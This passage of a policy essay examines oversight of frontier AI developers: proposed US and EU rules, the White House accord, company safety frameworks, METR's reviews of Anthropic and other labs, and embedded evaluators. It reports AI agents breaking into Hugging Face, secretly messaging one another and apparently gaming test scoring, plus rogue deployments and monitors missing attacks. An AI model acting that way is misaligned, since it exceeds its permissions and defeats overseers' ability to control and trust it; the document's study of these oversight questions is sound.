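4. If it ever finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model.

These powers have limits. The developer chooses and pays its examiners, although it is barred from having a financial interest in its compliance auditor or tying that auditor's pay to the result. It can forbid the compliance auditor to copy or remove documents. The public would see redacted reports, and the verification reports would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, but officials could see the unredacted verification reports and challenge overly broad redactions.

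The bill would also shorten some of the delays that outsiders faced in 2026. A developer would have to report a critical incident within 72 hours of having "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, though the bill doesn't define the term. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 15 August, 26 days before it notified the Australian agency. But the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill doesn't require the department to tell the Australian government.

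Its provisions on individuals are weaker. Large developers must register points of contact with the Commerce Department, but the primary contact is responsible only for receiving inquiries. The audit and verification provisions require a lead auditor to sign and certify the findings, but don't require any executive to sign for the release.

The bill may change considerably before a vote. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision to preserve state laws that offer more protection, but that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The bill will lapse if it does not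 pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

Anthropic has circulated a competing draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, developers could pay them, and only a federal judge could order a model's suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

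### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers whose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can request documents and information, and can demand access to a model to test it. A company that ignores a request, or answers with incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

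Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter covers more of the people who decide than American state law does. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it and providing internal assurance. A senior executive who monitors the risk should not also run research or product development, since that executive would then be checking launches they need to happen.

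The Code also covers particular decisions. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report justifying its view that the risks are acceptable. The report must describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders' views informed that decision. If Tamarack had signed, it would have had to describe the telephone call in some form, though it could have chosen the wording.

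Signatories to the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Most of these deadlines are stricter than SB 53's, but under both sets of rules the details go to officials. The public gets only summaries of frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European rules therefore require developers to disclose the most about who decided and how, but only to one office in Brussels.

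### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

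Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to designate an independent board committee. The committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length.

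At Tamarack, such a committee could learn that the monitor had failed to meet the safety lead's limit, while the public read only that it had stopped 93% of attacks. Its members could ask the auditor what had worried her and the safety lead why she had wanted a delay. The four commitments don't require a company to publish anything, so the public would see none of this unless the company chose to release it. They also set no deadline, so a company could comply with the accord even if it showed its committee the auditor's report a month after the release.

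"Independent" needs some care too. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him.

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. However, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves, which will make it harder for them to argue later that audits and board committees are unworkable.

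### Approval and dissent in the companies' frameworks

Most of these laws make developers follow frameworks they write themselves, so the frameworks' provisions on who decides matter a great deal. Three companies' documents differ in how clearly they identify the approver.

| Developer | Who approves | How staff can object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | The chief executive or a designee, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the framework |
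| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; since the 2026 rewrite, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases | Staff can report a breach to the officer anonymously |
| Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025) | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", with several internal councils as examples | The framework sets out no channel |

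OpenAI's version makes it clearest whom an overseer should question, since one person makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's is the least helpful, because an outsider who wanted to question whoever approved a model would first have to find out which council had met and who sat on it.

None of the versions in the table includes a promise to record who argued against a release. The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic also suit complaints that somebody has broken the rules, whereas Tamarack's safety lead objects that the chief executive used his authority badly. Her memo would survive only if the company happened to keep it.

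OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. More people would therefore notice if the chief executive overrode the group. This could also give an outside interviewer more than one witness.

A law could close much of the disclosure gap by requiring developers to include dissent in their decision records. Courts and some central banks already publish who voted against a decision. An AI developer could show dissenters' names to an auditor without making them public.

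### Making one person answerable

Recording dissent shows who was against a release. Regulators in finance go further and settle beforehand which person will answer if things go wrong.

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained of an "accountability firewall" around senior bankers, who could blame collective decisions or claim that nobody had told them. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, is meant to remove those excuses. Each bank divides its main responsibilities among named people whom regulators have approved. Each person has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was in charge of that area. It can fine or ban that person if it shows they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

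One case under the regime resembles a model release. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023, five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. The PRA did not have to show that he had lied or meant harm.

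The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of survey respondents thought it had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, since the respondents were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules. The regime also burdens firms, and in 2025 the British government proposed reforms meant to halve that burden while keeping the principle of individual responsibility.

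The United States relies on attestation, in which a company or a named officer formally vouches that a claim is true. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They vouch that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material untruth, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

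Official evaluations of the Act have concentrated on the audits of internal controls that accompany the signatures. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies exempt from those audits corrected their published accounts more often than companies subject to them. Exempt companies are smaller, which may explain part of the difference. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2009 that companies subject to the audits spent an average of $2.3 million a year complying with the internal-control rules, even after reforms meant to reduce the cost. Neither result isolates the effect of requiring an executive to sign.

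Prosecutors can also fail to convict an executive who signed. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an AI developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a regular statement of compliance. An earlier version of the bill would have made the signatory swear to it under penalty of perjury. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that regulators explain what is expected of managers under the Senior Managers Regime when their firms use AI. That proposal applies to banks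 and insurers and would not cover the companies that build the models.

The usual objection to personal liability is that it produces defensive paperwork. Managers who can avoid a fine by proving they took "reasonable steps" will collect evidence of those steps. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives ask dozens of subordinates to sign certificates that support their own. At Tamarack, the chief executive might commission a consultant's letter saying that 7% is within industry norms, and ask the safety lead not to put her worries in writing. Or he might make her the responsible officer, which would leave her liable for a release she had no power to stop.

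Some of that paperwork would be useful. Subordinates who have to sign may pass on bad news they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and even a self-serving file is more useful to an investigator than no file. The worst results come from asking an executive to certify something nobody can check. Accountants broadly agree on how to measure revenue, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is "safe", so an executive's signature on that claim would mainly show that the executive had good legal advice.

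A narrower attestation would avoid much of this. Tamarack's chief executive could sign a half-page statement that the tests ran for nine of the planned twenty-one days, that the monitor missed 7% of attacks against a limit of 2%, that the safety lead advised a delay, and that he read her memo and accepted the risk. An auditor could check each of these facts against the files. Signing would take him a few minutes if he had already read the two-page memo.

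## Outside reviews and staff interviews

An auditor would need the test logs, the memo and probably an hour with the safety lead to check the half-page statement that Tamarack's chief executive might sign. An outside reviewer tries to get such evidence by reading internal documents, sending written questions, asking for formal assurances on points that no outsider can test, and interviewing some of the staff. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's account.

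METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has carried out several of these reviews, mostly of Anthropic, and has written frankly about the terms it accepted. It examines developers' claims about the risks from their models. In these reviews, employees mainly provide facts about the models, and METR doesn't try to judge whether executives made good decisions.

### The pilot review of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees wrote an internal review of the report, and METR wrote an external one.

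METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in an appendix. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report, including the passages it planned to redact and the replacement wording. METR soon received a draft of the internal review too, so it could see the internal reviewers' objections. Anthropic also shared samples from earlier tests of Claude Opus 4's behaviour and the evidence it had used to conclude that the model fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR could question staff in a shared Slack channel.

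METR then drew up what it calls an assurance checklist, which listed the assumptions its assessment would rest on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that METR had received everything Anthropic's researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. An outsider can't verify either assumption by running the model. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew of a mistake a chance to object.

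One of the answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This could have happened without anyone lying, because a company can misremember how it trained its own model.

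METR wanted to test the checklist answers against the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR privately contact those volunteers, and other employees, for one-to-one interviews. This was a good design, but METR had done only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's account and the company's.

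METR asked Anthropic for further detail on five matters. Four were technical, such as how Anthropic had estimated the increase in computing power between models, a figure METR could not verify directly. The fifth was whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of policy breaches related to sabotage risk. None of the five matters concerned who had approved the model's release or who had objected to it.

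METR's published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. It also told readers which redactions had mattered to its conclusions and that it considered them appropriate, an assurance that a company can't credibly give about its own redactions.

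### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer settle the question because the models were reaching the maximum scores. The company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

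METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, is highly critical of the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely". Anthropic also told respondents at the top of the form that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, which may have nudged some towards ruling it out.

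Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

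Someone who read only that sentence of the Risk Report would have concluded that Anthropic's staff were unanimous. The initial answers were public in a separate document about the model, but METR learned about the missing answer through correspondence with Anthropic. The correction therefore depended on METR asking and Anthropic answering candidly.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Since the model was already public, the review came far too late to affect its release. METR started the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May.

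METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. It published a second version of its review that assumed both corrections, but advised readers to rely on the first version. METR (2026) had done much the same in March, when it reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the developer got wrong before the reviewer intervened.

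Rewording alone could not resolve METR's larger objections. Its main objection was that AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction, so ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes, along with changes to how the company reviews and redacts these reports. The timing is consistent with a response to METR's criticisms but doesn't show that they caused the changes.

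### The next report, and what Anthropic redacted

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. The October review was light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR had far more information for the November review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company sets such a threshold so that it can prepare before the danger is serious. Two parties can therefore agree that present risk is low and still have an important disagreement about whether preparations should have begun.

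The review drew on a separate investigation, which METR describes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it had access to, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews had a wide scope, fixed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

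METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers about these redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and worsen the risk that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

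His argument is a reasonable case against publishing the evidence, but it doesn't explain why METR should be the only outsider to see it. METR admits that its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and other outside experts might have read the same evidence differently. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected data for it, did some of the analysis and commented on its work. METR needed them because they knew the subject better than anyone, but relying on them makes a second reading more valuable. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for the full report. A committee could read it in private without revealing anything to competitors.

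Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested its own outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

### Four developers at once

Anthropic can look more worrying than its competitors simply because it lets people look. METR tried to get around this with a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* deals with "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs without anyone at the company knowing or having given permission. The pilot went as follows:

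1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy and not for approval.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

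None of the four companies could veto the public report, which was an improvement over the reviews of Anthropic. But a company could withdraw without any public notice before it approved the use of its information. By then it could already have read its private report, and a company with an embarrassing one would have had the most reason to withdraw. Readers therefore can't tell whether any other company took part and then withdrew.

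METR openly says that it offered this exit because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this dependence influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and some interesting supporting details were removed from the report without any note to readers. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

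Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice. But a reviewer who needs to be invited back may demand stronger proof for criticism than for praise, and readers can't measure how much stronger. METR stands by its conclusions, and its volunteering all this is some evidence of its honesty. Money wouldn't remove the pressure. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates* page, but no donor can give it the right to enter a company that says no. A law like the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to retain an examiner, could grant that right.

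| METR's review | What METR had to work with | The developer's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Could review it before publication; Anthropic made no changes |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Could withhold non-public information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |
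| Automated research, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, written answers | Could redact or veto; Anthropic did neither |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could redact or veto; Anthropic did neither |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data, surveys, about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

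Anthropic redacted the most where METR had seen the most. This is to be expected, since a reviewer with more access has more confidential information to reveal, but it means the public learned less from METR's wider access than one might hope.

### What the proposed access levels would reach

METR negotiated its access case by case. Several groups have instead proposed standard levels of access, so that developers and regulators mean the same thing by "an external evaluation".

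*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. At AL1, evaluators can send a model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built and tested it. At AL2, they can see some of the model's inner workings and get substantial information. At AL3, they have full access to the inner workings and comprehensive information. The scheme is meant to clarify the European Code of Practice, which provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

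At the comprehensive level, an AL3 evaluator at Tamarack would see full internal test reports, with their methods, thresholds and results, so the evaluator should find the 7% miss rate and could well find the 2% limit. But nothing in the lists of model access and information would entitle the evaluator to the safety lead's memo, the chief executive's message or an interview with either of them. Charnock and colleagues were writing about how to test models for dangerous capabilities, so this omission is not an oversight. Still, a government that adopted AL3 as its definition of full access would leave out access to the people who make the decisions.

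The time evaluators get also matters. The European Code suggests at least 20 working days for most model evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, is mainly about the evaluator's independence, but it also calls for "sufficient technical access" to whatever is being evaluated. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, has published an account of how it complies. SecureBio discloses who paid, refuses funding that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods and write-up. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but can't use redaction to hide an unfavourable result. The account doesn't mention interviews or decision records, but the redaction rule would be worth adding to any agreement about staff interviews.

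Miles Brundage and co-authors grade audits by how much confidence they justify, from time-limited audits to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Auditors at the upper end would almost certainly need to talk to staff, because detecting deception means comparing what people claim with what the files show. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly give compliance auditors access to personnel as well as records.

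Developers have fair reasons to be wary of outside reviews and staff interviews. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believed that no sensitive information had been reached. Each review also takes up employees' time. Other industries deal with these problems through confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises. These measures would suit memos and messages at least as well as model weights.

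### How to question the staff

Akash Wasil and co-authors have proposed semi-structured interviews as a way to oversee AI developers. The interviewer asks everyone the same core questions but can follow up on their answers. The shared questions make answers comparable, and the follow-ups make it hard to rely on rehearsed ones.

At Tamarack, an interviewer might ask everyone how long the attacks on the monitor were supposed to last, when they stopped, who decided to stop them, and whether anybody disagreed. The safety lead says she wanted a delay. The interviewer asks when she said so, in what form, and who else knew, and her answers provide a memo to request and perhaps another witness. The interviewer asks the chief executive the same core questions before he hears what she said. If he remembers a brief chat about scheduling and she remembers ten minutes about a failed test, the interviewer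 has learned something that isn't in the memo or his one-line message.

Much of what an overseer learns from staff interviews depends on who picks the interviewees. A company can pick people who know little or who are skilled at avoiding questions. Asking for volunteers is better, but an open call attracts enthusiasts and people with grievances, and the person with the most to lose may not come forward. An overseer with a staff list can choose interviewees itself, ideally combining people in relevant jobs with others picked at random.

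The number of interviews also matters. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer on a checklist is false, interviewing one employee at random gives a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and interviewing fifteen gives a 79% chance. The interviews reveal the false answer only if an employee who knows about it is willing to speak.

Employees are less likely to speak frankly with a manager in the room. METR's 2025 arrangement handled this well because the interviews were one-to-one and METR could privately approach people, including those who hadn't volunteered. A company lawyer has a better reason to attend than a manager, since employees may not know which subjects are legally privileged. The parties could instead agree on the forbidden subjects beforehand, as METR and Anthropic seem to have done in 2026, but then the overseer should be free to publish the list. Otherwise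 a company could declare its worst problem too sensitive to discuss. Even a private interview offers limited protection in a team of five, where colleagues can easily guess who said what. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has also given employees at every developer a reason to be careful.

Interviewers also need to know which kinds of questions employees can answer reliably. An engineer who attended a meeting can usually say whether anyone objected, but may be a poor judge of how much AI speeds up their own work. METR distrusts surveys on that subject because its earlier experiments with software developers made it doubt that people estimate the effect well. In the 2026 interviews, Anthropic's staff described dramatic gains, which METR found hard to interpret. Agreement among several employees doesn't settle a question if they all heard the answer at the same company meeting.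 A dated message or log entry that would look different if the answer were false is much better evidence.

### The Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders wanted to know what the agents had done and why. They also wanted to know what had happened at OpenAI beforehand, including how staff had trained the model and whether anyone had noticed it behaving this way.

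On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents, covering what investigators should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. A month later it published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

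These findings answer much of the first set of questions, partly because the agents left an enormous written record, much larger than people usually leave. The agents' messages can't establish who at OpenAI chose the training methods, what those people expected to happen, or whether an engineer had raised concerns about similar behaviour in an earlier run. To learn that, an investigator would need training records, internal messages and interviews.

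The Medicare case shows why the second set matters. That breach came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered it only after that attack. If somebody had noticed the breach in June, the company might have had time to tighten its test environments before July. An investigator could ask whoever supervised the June run when they first looked at its logs, and check the answer against the record of who opened them.

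## Evaluators working inside the companies

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

Embedded evaluation should make this less likely. Outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can return to a question, notice that a file is missing and ask the person who keeps it. But companies use the term for very different arrangements, and it helps to ask the same five things about each one:

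- What may the evaluator see?
- Whom may it question?
- Who sets its agenda?
- What may it publish?
- Who pays for the work, and who can end it?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an evaluator that can read everything but needs permission to publish may be very useful to the company but useless to anyone else.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

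On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that developers should slow down. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to the one it could take alone, letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's own reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him conceding the basic weakness of disclosure more plainly than chief executives usually do: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

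*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under Amodei's terms, evaluators would stay permanently and have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could speak directly to employees. They would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

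Altman replied more briefly the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competitors copy such promises because recruits, customers and journalists start asking why they haven't done the same. He calls the result a "Race to the Top". Altman's quick reply fits the theory well. But a competitor can match a public promise in an afternoon, while the terms that give the promise any value take much longer to negotiate.

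### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated with evaluators in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposed remedy was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, but an employee who sat in on every conversation would make private interviews impossible. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That might be tolerable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

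Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

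The anonymous sources could still be right despite these replies. Anthropic was describing its current talks, which had already changed, and it admitted wanting approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text, but a company can control what a report reveals without that approval if it can redact enough of it. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much such a clause restricts the evaluator depends largely on how broadly the contract defines "confidential".

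OpenAI's account of its standard practice is also hard to reconcile with a pilot it had run that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers were accompanied on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

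Even these terms were better than those evaluators had accepted a few years earlier. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says this work should not have been mistaken for an audit.

### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may otherwise share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

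METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the parties define beforehand. METR may then publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since METR's public objection to a redaction could embarrass the company more than the redacted text would have.

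METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
3. The top tier adds employee-level access, with similar publication rights.

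SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. There's a decent argument for starting reviewers in the lowest tier, particularly in biology, where a careless report could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic can then read a newcomer's first review, suppress it, and decide whether to move the newcomer to a higher tier. The arrangement also fits awkwardly with SecureBio's statement that it keeps control of its write-ups.

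The promise of narrow redactions already needs some qualification. On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from that assessment, which is a very broad category. METR may have done this work under separate terms, in which case the October terms have not yet been seriously tested. If the October terms did apply, they were much looser than they sounded. METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so the right to dispute a redaction is least useful when the redacted information is simple.

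In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six evaluators "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He has a point, but a small team can learn a lot by sampling. Suppose a company makes 400 decisions a year under its safety policy, and 20 of them break it. An evaluator who checks 20 decisions at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one decision breaks the policy, the chance is 5%. A team of six could discover that a company habitually ignores its own rules, but it could easily miss a single disastrous violation unless an employee pointed it out.

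### Who pays the evaluators

Before it announced the arrangement with METR, Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September, the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

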